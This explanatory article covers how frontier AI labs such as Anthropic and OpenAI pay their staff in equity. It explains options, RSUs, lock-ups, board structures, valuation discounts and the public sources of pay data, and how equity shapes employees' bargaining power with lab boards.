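# Pay and staff bargaining power at frontier AI labs

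## How AI labs pay and govern themselves

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Fairly few people know how to train these models well, and labs compete for them with pay that comes largely in shares. Staff have sometimes used their scarcity to press for changes in how executives and directors run a lab. In the best-known case, in November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board reversed its dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Pay affects this bargaining power because whether employees can afford to quit depends partly on shares they have not yet earned or cannot yet sell.

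### The main labs in December 2026

The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic is the only one that is both an independent AI company and publicly traded. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the biggest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

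SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and in May Musk said xAI would cease to exist as a separate company (Lange, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*). The division was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls Anthropic the first major AI lab to reach an IPO, which is right only if xAI is not counted because it is part of SpaceX.

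OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but by September Altman was saying the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the expected date has since slipped to the first half of 2027, and that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion and at least $1.4 trillion it had in mind in September.

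Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's AI lab is a division of Meta. Both parent companies have been publicly traded for years, so their AI researchers hold shares whose price depends on advertising at least as much as on AI. Former xAI staff are in a similar position, because the price of their shares now also depends on rockets and satellites.

### What leaves with the staff, and what stays

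Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees when it listed, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $280 million per employee, and only some of those employees design and run the training of new models. The ratio is a crude measure, since much of the company's value lies in things that no employee could take with them if they left.

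An AI company would keep considerable assets if its researchers left. It owns its model weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. If half the researchers resigned, customers could still use the existing model the next day. The company would also keep its computing contracts, which reserve chips and data centres for it, and its customers, who have signed with the company rather than with its researchers.

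Researchers who leave a lab take knowledge that is hard to list. The lab's code and documents record what worked, but much of what its researchers know is never written down, such as which promising ideas failed at small scale and why, what a sudden jump in a model's error rate halfway through a training run usually means, and which shortcuts cause trouble months later. A newcomer can read the code but can't question someone who has left. Teams also have value beyond that of their individual members, because people who have run several large projects together know whom to ask and whose hunches to trust. A group of thirty keeps that value if they all move to the same rival but mostly loses it if they scatter to different employers, which is one reason a joint departure can hurt a lab more than the same number of separate resignations.

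If a lab lost the people who build its models, the damage would show up late, in the next model. Customers can switch, so a lab that falls behind soon loses business. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut. Nobody in that account blames departures, but it does suggest how quickly a lab's income can stall when one release falls short.

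Computing contracts can turn from an asset into a burden, because chips cost much the same whether or not a lab has people who know what to run on them. SpaceX spent $15.83 billion on AI computing infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lange. As long as people rather than models choose the experiments, a lab that spends on this scale needs its researchers more, even though their wages are a smaller share of its costs.

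### The parts of a pay package

A hypothetical engineer's pay illustrates the basic terms. Salary is fixed cash pay, and the engineer receives $300,000 a year whatever happens to the company. A bonus is extra cash that depends on a condition, such as results or staying until a set date, and the engineer receives $60,000 after a good year. An equity grant is a promise of shares, or of rights linked to shares, that an employee earns over time. On joining, the engineer gets a grant that the lab values at $1.2 million. Grants take several legal forms (stock options, restricted stock units and, formerly at OpenAI, profit participation units), and the form greatly affects what the employee ends up with.

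Vesting is the schedule on which the employee earns the grant. If the grant vests in equal monthly parts over four years, the engineer earns $25,000 worth of shares a month, at the original price. A cliff is an initial period before any of the grant vests. With a one-year cliff, the engineer gets the first $300,000 worth of shares all at once after twelve months, and gets none if they quit before then.

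Total compensation adds the three parts together, counting one year's portion of the equity grant. The engineer's comes to $660,000, of which 45 per cent is equity. This total is less certain than the salary because the equity's value depends on a share price that will have changed by the time the engineer can sell.

When employees can sell their shares depends on whether the lab is listed. Shares in a private company have no public market, and the company usually restricts sales, so staff often wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of some of their shares to investors. A lab might, for example, let each employee sell up to a fifth of their vested shares to an investment fund at a price fixed in advance. Between tender offers, employees with valuable shares may not have enough cash to buy a house.

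A stock market listing ends that problem, though not at once. A lock-up is a period after the listing during which existing holders may not sell, and Anthropic's is a good example because it opens in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an investor's column that works through the company's prospectus, gives the timetable:

| Date | Shares that holders become free to sell |
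| --- | --- |
| First day of trading | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The first release covered current and former employees and consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders. Later releases also include other shareholders, so the table does not show how much staff can sell on each date. More shares are released after each earnings report until all of them can be sold.

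Holders risk a fall in the share price while they wait to sell. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, a fall of about a fifth, and anyone still under lock-up could not sell. SpaceX also staggered its release. Its first lock-up expiry more than doubled the number of shares in public hands, and another 12.9 billion were due to follow by mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. According to the same report, Anthropic considered making rank-and-file employees sell through preset trading plans. Employees would fix the terms of a sale in advance, giving up the choice of when to sell even after the lock-up ends.

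### What a board does, and whom it answers to

A company's board of directors oversees its executives. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions, such as a merger, a new issue of shares or a sale of the company. It does not run the business day to day. Most directors have other jobs and depend on executives for much of what they know about the company.

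Legal form determines who chooses the directors and what they must aim for. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They may treat staff well, even at high cost, as long as this plausibly serves the shareholders in the long run. Such a board can easily weigh a credible threat of mass resignation, because losing the staff could reduce the value of the shares.

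A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its stated mission, and in many nonprofits they choose their own successors. Nobody outside the board can then vote them out, although a state attorney general can step in if they abuse their position. OpenAI had a board of this kind in 2023, and it controlled the business that employed the staff. Such directors can argue that even a very large loss of commercial value is acceptable if the mission calls for it. Employees who want the directors to change course have to persuade them that the mission itself would suffer, or make staying on the board so uncomfortable that they resign.

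A public benefit corporation lies between the two. It has shareholders and may make a profit, but its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before listing, sets out three interests its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific purpose, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Employees are plainly among the people affected. A director of such a company could therefore give weight to a staff protest on any of the three grounds.

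The duty to balance leaves directors wide discretion. Under Delaware's statute, a director meets it by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must hold either 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Employees can therefore sue only as shareholders, however badly a decision affects them. An employee who owns $2 million of stock has the same right to sue as an investment fund, and a good many at Anthropic probably now own that much.

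Since directors have so much latitude, the power to appoint and remove them tends to matter more than the wording of their duties. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board, while the founders and staff hold special share classes with their own votes. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, which has also been a public benefit corporation since a restructuring in October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation and said it might lead some investors to discount the shares. The comparison is doubtful as a measure of power, because a foundation that can replace the directors constrains a company more than a duty that few people can enforce.

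Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and the former xAI are governed by a parent company's board, and their staff are a small part of the parent's workforce. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of them at Meta. Staff who protest at either company have to persuade the founders, or executives who answer to them, because the directors have little independent power to concede.

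### How equity connects pay with power

After thirty months in the job, the hypothetical engineer has vested $750,000 of the grant at its original price and would forfeit the remaining $450,000 by resigning. If the share price has tripled since the grant, those unvested shares are now worth $1.35 million. Equity therefore gives staff the strongest reason to stay when the lab is doing well, because anyone who leaves loses that money unless a rival employer makes up the difference.

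Equity also gives staff a financial interest in what the board decides. If a decision halves the company's value, it also halves the value of an engineer's vested shares, and resigning won't recover the loss. Employees therefore have a strong reason to object to such a decision, and an equally strong reason to hope the objection works without anyone having to leave. Their interest may not match the lab's public purpose. Someone with most of their wealth in the company's shares may resist a cautious decision that lowers the share price, even if they would have supported it if they were paid only a salary.

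Compton puts the combined equity of Anthropic's employees at a reported $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Early employees probably hold far more than that and recent hires far less. The total does not show how much has vested.

For an employee deciding whether to resign, the split between vested and unvested shares matters more than the total. Someone who leaves a listed lab normally loses only the unvested shares. They keep the vested ones, including any still under lock-up, and can sell them when the restriction ends. Someone who leaves a private lab may have to wait for a tender offer, and the company may not let former staff take part. A listing therefore makes it easier to leave, since people who have sold enough shares can live without a salary for years. They also have less to lose if the board's decision turns out badly, and so less reason to fight it.

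## What an equity grant is worth

When a lab offers an engineer a $1.2 million equity grant, that figure is the grant value, which is the number of shares multiplied by their price on one day. The realised value is what the engineer receives on selling the shares, perhaps years later and at a different price, minus any cost of buying them. At a fast-growing lab, one value can be several times the other. The gap also depends on the grant's legal form, because options, restricted stock units and OpenAI's old profit units respond differently to a falling price and are taxed at different times. Most frontier labs are American, so American tax rules apply to most of their staff.

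### Stock options

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. For example, a lab might grant an employee 10,000 options with a strike price of $20, the value of a share that day. The options vest over four years. Once an option has vested, the employee can exercise it by paying the company $20 for a share. Options usually expire ten years after the grant, or much sooner if the employee leaves.

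At exercise, each option has a payoff of

*max(share price − strike price, 0)*

If the share price has reached $50, the payoff is $30 an option, or $300,000 in all. If it has fallen to $15, nobody would pay $20 for a share, so the payoff is zero.

An unexpired option is worth more than what exercising it now would pay, because the share price may still rise. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard model for pricing options, values a five-year option to buy a $100 share for $100 at about $55, if the share price has a yearly volatility of 60 per cent and the interest rate is 4 per cent. An offer of "$1 million in options" could therefore mean options worth $1 million, or it could mean options on $1 million worth of shares, in which case the options are worth about $550,000 under the same assumptions.

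Holders of most options owe tax when they exercise them, at ordinary income rates, on the difference between the share price and the strike price. Incentive stock options are exempt from ordinary income tax at exercise, and if the holder keeps the shares for long enough, the whole gain is taxed as a capital gain on sale. The paper gain at exercise can still trigger the Alternative Minimum Tax, a parallel calculation that limits how far tax breaks can reduce a person's bill. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, lists this tax among the things Anthropic staff should plan for.

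Exercising too early can be worse than never exercising. If the employee in the example exercises every option when the shares are worth $50, they pay $200,000 and may owe tax on a $300,000 gain. If the price then drops to $15 before they can sell, the shares are worth $150,000, but any tax owed is still based on the $50 price. Eqvista's *How Pre-IPO Liquidity Is Changing Employee Compensation* describes the worst outcome as a large tax bill on shares that the holder cannot sell.

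Anthropic's early options carry little of this price risk. The company's final prospectus lists 1.77 billion outstanding options with an average strike price of $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public at $83, so holders could exercise their options for about $5.2 billion and receive shares worth $147 billion. Because the strike price is so low, the options behave almost like shares. If the share price halved to $41.50, the average payoff would drop by 52 per cent, from $80.09 to $38.59 per option. A new employee's options with an $83 strike price would have a payoff of zero.

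### Restricted stock units

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the holder a share, at no charge, once stated conditions are met. Its payoff is the share price, so if the price halves, the unit's value halves too. The unit becomes worthless only if the share does.

A listed company grants a fixed number of units and delivers shares on each vesting date. The shares' value that day counts as ordinary income, and the company usually sells or holds back some of them to cover the tax. An employee who keeps the rest takes the same risk as any other shareholder. If the price later falls, they have still paid tax on the higher value and have only a capital loss to set against other gains.

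Private companies often add a second condition, a stock market listing or a sale of the company. Without it, employees would owe tax on every vesting date for shares they could not sell. The second condition postpones both delivery and tax, but someone who has worked for four years may still own no shares. Many such units expire if no listing or sale happens within a set period, commonly seven years. If the company lists, several years of units can become taxable income at once, and a lock-up may then stop the employee from selling more than the tax requires.

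Much of the reported value of staff equity can still be unearned. Anthropic's prospectus, according to EconoTimes, lists 1.03 billion RSUs whose holders had not yet met the service condition when trading began. At $83 each, these are worth $85 billion, more than a third of the $232 billion in staff equity that Compton reported. The $232 billion also leaves out shares that employees already owned outright, so it is a poor measure of staff wealth. The value of staff awards also changes quickly with the share price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put it at over $270 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17.

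### OpenAI's profit participation units

From 2019, OpenAI ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors and staff could earn. OpenAI granted employees profit participation units (PPUs), a form of equity that few other companies have tried. Each PPU gave its holder a claim on the subsidiary's future profits, within the cap, but no vote. PPUs vested over time like RSUs and did not have to be exercised.

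OpenAI had no profits to share, so in practice a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay for it. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes an early tender offer in which investors bought these units from staff. In December 2024 the technology investor SoftBank offered about 400 current and former employees $210 a unit, up to a total of $1.6 billion, or an average of up to about $4 million each (Fortune, 2024). Only people who had received units more than two years earlier could take part. Fortune calls the units RSUs, but OpenAI's staff equity at the time consisted of PPUs. If the tender price fell, holders lost in proportion, as they would with RSUs.

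OpenAI's PPUs became common stock in the restructuring of October 2025, and newer grants are often RSUs (Aspiriant, *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI*, 2026). Altman had told staff that May, in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, that the company would replace its capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that all holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", though it does not mention PPUs by name. The jobs site Built In still describes OpenAI's staff equity as PPUs, which is out of date.

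Former PPU holders gained an uncapped claim and may also have a tax advantage over newer colleagues. Aspiriant says sales of PPUs typically produced capital gains, and it expects holders of equity from before the restructuring to pay capital gains tax in a tender offer. RSUs produce ordinary income. The top federal rates are 20 per cent on long-term capital gains and 37 per cent on ordinary income, so the difference on $1 million of equity can reach about $170,000, before smaller surcharges and state tax.

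### The headline formula

Recruiters and pay websites usually calculate total compensation like this:

*yearly total compensation = salary + expected bonus + grant value ÷ vesting years*

A hypothetical engineer has a salary of $320,000, no bonus and a $1.6 million RSU grant that vests over four years. At a share price of $80, the grant is 20,000 units, or 5,000 a year. The number of units stays fixed when the share price changes.

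| Invented case | Equity per year | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share price stays at $80 | $400,000 | $720,000 |
| Share price halves to $40 | $200,000 | $520,000 |
| Share price triples to $240 | $1,200,000 | $1,520,000 |
| Price stays at $80, with a 30% discount because the engineer cannot sell | $280,000 | $600,000 |

The first three totals are what the shares would sell for at each price. The last is a judgement about how much cash the engineer would accept today in place of the grant, and two people with the same grant could reasonably choose different amounts.

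How much employees get for their equity can depend heavily on when they sell, as it did at Anthropic. Staff could sell in a tender offer in April 2026 at a company valuation of $350 billion, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, a newsletter from a marketplace for private shares. Investors in the Series H round valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it listed at $1.5 trillion in November. An employee who sold in April got roughly a quarter of what the same stake would have fetched at the listing, with a small adjustment for new shares issued in between. Selling may still have been sensible, since nobody could be sure in April that the price would rise.

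### Which share price to use

The value of a grant depends on the share price, and a private company can have two. Investors in a funding round normally buy preferred shares, which come with extra rights, while employees get common shares. The main right is a liquidation preference. Suppose investors pay $2 billion for a tenth of a company, valuing it at $20 billion, and the company later sells for $5 billion. A tenth of the proceeds would be $500 million, but the preference lets the investors take back their $2 billion first, which leaves the other shareholders $3 billion instead of $4.5 billion.

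Pricing common shares as if they were preferred makes a grant look more valuable than it is. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) modelled the share classes of 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that the headline price overstated the value of common shares by 56 per cent on average. At that average, an employee's common share with a headline price of $100 would be worth about $64.

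The correction is probably smaller at the leading labs. A liquidation preference matters most when a company might sell for little more than investors put in. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists a preference of one times the purchase price for the company's Series H-1 shares, and the whole Series H round raised $65 billion, about 7 per cent of the valuation. That preference would have cost employees little unless Anthropic had lost most of its value. Preferred shares normally convert to common shares when a company lists, which ends the preference. If all of OpenAI's holders still own the same type of stock, the correction there is zero, though a later funding round could bring preferences back.

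The other price comes from an appraiser. Section 409A of the US tax code penalises employees whose options have a strike price below the fair value of a share on the day of the grant, so private companies pay for an independent valuation of their common shares, usually at least once a year. The 409A price tends to be lower than the investors' price. Companies like a low valuation because it gives new staff a low strike price. The valuation can also be months out of date when the company is growing quickly.

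Valuing RSUs at the 409A price will therefore often give an estimate that is too low, and using the preferred price will often give one that is too high. A recent tender offer is usually a better guide, since buyers spent their own money on employees' shares. For options, a low 409A price helps the employee. If the appraiser values a common share at $30 and informed investors would pay $45 for it, the option has a payoff of $15 on the first day.

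### Dilution

Dilution is the fall in an existing shareholder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's recent funding rounds and would have held 32.5 per cent without them, according to a statement quoted by Sherwood News. Microsoft did not necessarily lose money, because when new investors pay a fair price, the company gains cash equal to the value of the new shares and each old share keeps its value.

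Dilution lowers an estimate of a grant's value that starts from the value of the whole company. If a lab's valuation doubles while its share count grows by a quarter, each share rises by 60 per cent rather than doubling. A projection of the price of a single share already allows for dilution, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

When a lab issues shares as pay, it receives work for them instead of cash. OpenAI told investors that its stock-based compensation came to $4.4 billion in 2024, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*. That was about 2.8 per cent of its $157 billion valuation that year. The following year, stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million for each of some 4,000 employees, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, but the valuation had risen to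 $500 billion, so the total fell to about 1.2 per cent of it. These are accounting costs and only roughly match the number of new shares, but they suggest that a lab can pay its staff more each year and dilute them less, as long as its valuation rises faster than its pay.

OpenAI has an unusual source of future dilution. The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to significantly more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Employees who still hold shares would then own a smaller part of a much more valuable company. The warrant has little effect on the estimated value of a grant for anyone who plans to sell within a few years.

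Share counts also mislead people comparing offers. Forge gives a May price of $589.01 for Anthropic's Series H-1 shares, seven times the price at the November listing, yet the whole company was worth less in May. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.6 billion shares in May and 18 billion at the listing, so the company probably split its shares in between. A candidate who is offered "20,000 units" needs to know the total number of shares, including those the company has promised but not yet issued.

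### Waiting to sell, and owning too much of one company

A share that its owner cannot sell is worth less than an identical one that they can. The discount depends on whether and when the owner would otherwise have sold. In *How Much Can Marketability Affect Security Values?*, Longstaff (1995) calculated an upper limit on this discount by imagining an investor with perfect timing, who would have sold at the highest price reached while sales were barred. At a yearly volatility of 60 per cent, the limit is 39 per cent if the owner cannot sell for six months and 58 per cent if they cannot sell for a year.

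Real employees don't have perfect timing. Finnerty (2012), in *An Average-Strike Put Option Model of the Marketability Discount*, assumed an investor with no timing skill. At the same volatility, this model gives discounts of about 10 per cent for six months, 13 per cent for a year and 24 per cent for four years. The discount never exceeds about 32 per cent, however long the wait. The invented engineer's 30 per cent discount is therefore high for the delay alone, but it is easier to defend if it also covers the risk of having most of one's wealth in a single company.

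Regular tender offers let employees sell shares sooner, which shrinks the discount for the difficulty of selling. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), and Augment argues that tender offers now work as a form of pay. Employees who don't yet qualify for a tender offer benefit less. A 409A valuation normally includes this discount already, so an estimator who takes another 30 per cent off that price counts it twice and ends up with too low a value.

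A grant is also worth less to an employee because it concentrates their risk. An outside investor can hold a lab's shares as one of hundreds of investments. An employee may have most of their savings in the shares and also depend on the lab for a salary, so a bad year for the lab can reduce both their savings and their income. Hall and Murphy (2002), in *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, estimated how much guaranteed cash a risk-averse executive would accept in place of an option. The amount was often far below what the option cost the company.

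A simplified version of the method shows how much a grant's value depends on the employee's other savings. Suppose a grant will turn out to be worth either $200,000 or $3 million, with equal chances, for an average value of $1.6 million. Suppose also that each doubling of wealth matters equally to the employee. With $400,000 in other savings, they will end up with either $600,000 or $3.4 million. They would find this prospect as good as having about $1.43 million for certain, which is the square root of the product of those two amounts. Subtracting the savings values the grant at $1.03 million, a discount of 36 per cent from its average value. For someone with $4 million in savings, the same calculation gives $1.42 million, a discount of 11 per cent, so an identical grant is worth much more to the richer employee.

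### Leaving early, and later grants

The headline formula counts the whole grant, but many people leave before all of it vests. If the hypothetical engineer has a 15 per cent chance of leaving each year and the units vest at the end of each year, an average of 68 per cent of the grant will vest, worth $1.08 million at the original price. The chance of leaving lowers the value of the whole offer much more than it lowers pay for each year worked, since an engineer who stays for two full years still gets $400,000 of equity for each.

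A vesting cliff lowers the yearly value of a grant for anyone who leaves before it ends. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reported that OpenAI has removed its cliff, so new employees start earning equity immediately. The change is worth most to people who are unsure whether they will stay.

Being free to leave also has some value, but only for employees whom other companies want to hire. If the share price halves, the engineer can look for a job elsewhere with a new grant at current prices, and if it triples, they can stay and collect the gain. People who tend to leave after bad years therefore give up less than the 68 per cent figure suggests.

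Top-up grants raise the estimate. Suppose the engineer gets an extra $400,000 grant at the end of every year, each vesting over four years, and the share price doesn't change. Yearly pay rises from $720,000 in the first year to $820,000, $920,000 and then $1.02 million. In the fifth year, the original grant has run out and pay drops to $720,000. Without top-ups, it would have dropped to the $320,000 salary. Built In mentions top-ups at OpenAI, but a candidate should count them at full value only if the contract promises them, because a lab can cut future grants more easily than salaries.

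### How employees value equity in practice

Finance theory implies that most employees should value their equity at less than its market price, and some behave as though they do. *Employee Stock Option Exercises* (Huddart and Lang, 1996) studied more than 50,000 employees at eight companies and found that many exercised their options years before expiry. Exercising early typically meant giving up half the Black–Scholes value, which makes sense for people who want to reduce their risk or need the cash.

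Other employees seem to overvalue company shares, especially after the shares have done well. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, found that employees chose to put about 10 per cent of their own retirement contributions into their employer's shares where the shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40 per cent where they had done best. The higher allocations did not predict better returns afterwards. Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, found evidence that companies grant more options to ordinary staff when those staff are likely to be optimistic about the share price.

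These studies cover ordinary companies, and researchers at an AI lab may know more than outside investors about how its next model is going. They have also seen share prices rise faster than almost any employee in Benartzi's data did. An engineer who expects the rise to continue will value unvested shares more highly than a cautious adviser would, and want a larger offer from a rival before giving them up.

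## Where pay figures come from

Labs keep employment contracts private, so outsiders estimate pay from job advertisements, visa records, anonymous reports, leaks and company accounts. These sources cover different parts of a pay package, so two published figures for the same lab can differ by a factor of five and both be correct. An advertised salary, for example, leaves out shares, while a figure from company accounts may count only shares.

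### Salary ranges in job advertisements

Several American states make employers put a salary range in job advertisements. Colorado began in 2021, and California, Washington and New York followed in 2023. California's law requires employers with at least 15 staff to post the range they reasonably expect to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so most of their advertisements for technical jobs include a range.

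OpenAI had more than 450 open roles in the US in February 2026, according to Fore, and many of the salaries started above $200,000. A software engineering internship paid $60 an hour, which would come to about $125,000 over a full year. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at $315,000 to $560,000 on its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally.

The pay ranges in job advertisements come from the employer, and a lab that omits or misstates them risks a fine. But they cover only salary. California doesn't require employers to state the value of equity, and Washington requires only a general description of other pay, which the word "equity" more or less satisfies. If a lab pays an engineer $320,000 in salary and $400,000 a year in shares, the advertisement covers only 44 per cent of the engineer's pay.

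Wide salary ranges are also hard to interpret, because a lab may use one advertisement to hire at several levels of seniority, and the midpoint may not be anyone's salary. The best-known researchers seldom answer advertisements, since a lab's executives approach them directly and negotiate in private. Advertised ranges are a good guide to a lab's lowest salaries but a poor guide to its highest.

### Visa filings

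An employer that wants to hire a foreigner on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, must first tell the Labor Department the job title, the place of work and the wage. The wage must at least match both what the employer pays similar staff and the local norm for the occupation. The department publishes the filings every quarter with the employer's name, so anyone can look up a lab's filings.

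Business Insider reviewed the filings for the first quarter of 2025. It found 29 technical staff at OpenAI, with salaries from $200,000 to $530,000 and an average of $292,115. It also found 14 at Anthropic, with salaries from $300,000 to $690,000 and an average of $387,500.

The samples are too small to establish that Anthropic pays a third more, and Anthropic may have filed for more senior people that quarter. Job titles don't show seniority, because both labs call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whatever their rank. The filings also omit equity and any bonus that the employer doesn't guarantee, so a lab with lower salaries could still pay more overall.

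Visa filings give a wage for a particular job offer, which is more precise than the band in an advertisement. But they are not payroll records, since an employer can file for someone who never arrives, or file again for the same person after a move to another city. The filings also leave out American citizens, permanent residents and most holders of the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which many leading researchers use. After President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions in September 2025, employers had more reason to reserve them for highly paid staff, so the average wage in later filings may have risen even if nobody got a raise.

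### Self-reports

Levels.fyi is a website where employees enter their own pay, usually anonymously, and some upload an offer letter as proof. It splits each entry into salary, bonus and a yearly share of equity, and groups entries by employer, job and level. It is one of the few public sources that try to show total compensation for an ordinary engineer at a named lab.

Its equity figures are also its weakest. Suppose two engineers at a private lab have the same job and the same grant of 20,000 units over four years. One fills in the form on joining, when a unit is worth $80, and enters $400,000 a year of equity. The other waits until the price has reached $240 and enters $1.2 million. A median of many such entries mixes share prices from different years, and at a lab whose valuation has been rising, the older entries pull it below what staff now receive. The median can also overstate what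 new recruits are offered. They get fewer units if the price has tripled, but a visitor to the site may assume that today's offers match the gains of people who joined earlier.

People choose whether to enter their pay, so the sample is not random. Someone about to negotiate has a reason to look up the site and contribute, while someone who has been in the same job for six years may never think of it. Very highly paid researchers could reveal who they are by filling in the form. Users also make mistakes, such as entering a whole equity grant as a yearly amount or counting options as though they were free shares. These mistakes usually have little effect on the median at a company with tens of thousands of engineers, but at a lab with perhaps a dozen entries for a given level, three bad ones can move it noticeably.

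### Recruiters' figures and pay surveys

Recruiters and negotiation coaches see actual offers, often from several labs to the same person. Rora, a firm that helps candidates negotiate, published figures for new PhD graduates in AI that circulated widely in early 2024. In those figures, total annual compensation was about $865,000 at OpenAI and $855,000 at Anthropic. These totals are roughly two to three times the average salaries in the visa filings, mostly because they include equity.

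Rora's clients have offers worth negotiating, and usually more than one. Someone who accepts a lab's first offer without help doesn't appear in the data. The firm also gains from publicising large numbers, as do recruiters who earn a percentage of a first-year salary. The figures can still be accurate, but they probably describe the better-paid half of the market. They also predate a roughly tenfold rise in the value of OpenAI's shares and a much larger rise at Anthropic.

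An investor's estimate has similar problems. Tim Tully, a partner at Menlo Ventures, said in 2025 that research scientists' stock grants could range from $2 million to $4 million at a Series D startup, one raising its fourth main round of funding. Fore quotes him in an article about OpenAI, which was much larger than a Series D startup. Anthropic, in which Menlo had invested, had also passed that stage some years earlier. The range is also for whole grants, so over four years it comes to between $500,000 and $1 million a year.

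Companies that sell pay surveys to employers have better data because it comes from payrolls. They share the results mainly with the employers that take part, and competition law limits what they can reveal. For years, American regulators treated a pay survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic drew on at least five employers, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. Regulators withdrew that guidance in 2023, but many surveys still follow it. There are only about five frontier labs, and two or three of them dominate the hiring, so a survey could hardly publish a separate figure for them within those limits. It has to combine their data with data from ordinary technology companies, which lowers the result.

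### Press reports of offers

Newspapers mostly report the largest offers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Such offers affect what other staff ask for, but at most a few dozen people have received them.

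The people who describe these offers often have a stake in how others see them. In June 2025, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that Altman was exaggerating, and that only a few senior roles came with packages of about that size, which were not signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. Altman had an interest in portraying Meta's recruits as motivated by money, and Meta had an interest in keeping future candidates from expecting similar offers.

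Headline figures usually add up several years of pay and assume everything goes well. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if he received top bonuses and Meta's shares grew extraordinarily. Meta disputed the description. Even if the report was accurate, the package would have averaged at most $250 million a year, and the guaranteed part may have been far smaller. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta some months later on unpublished terms.

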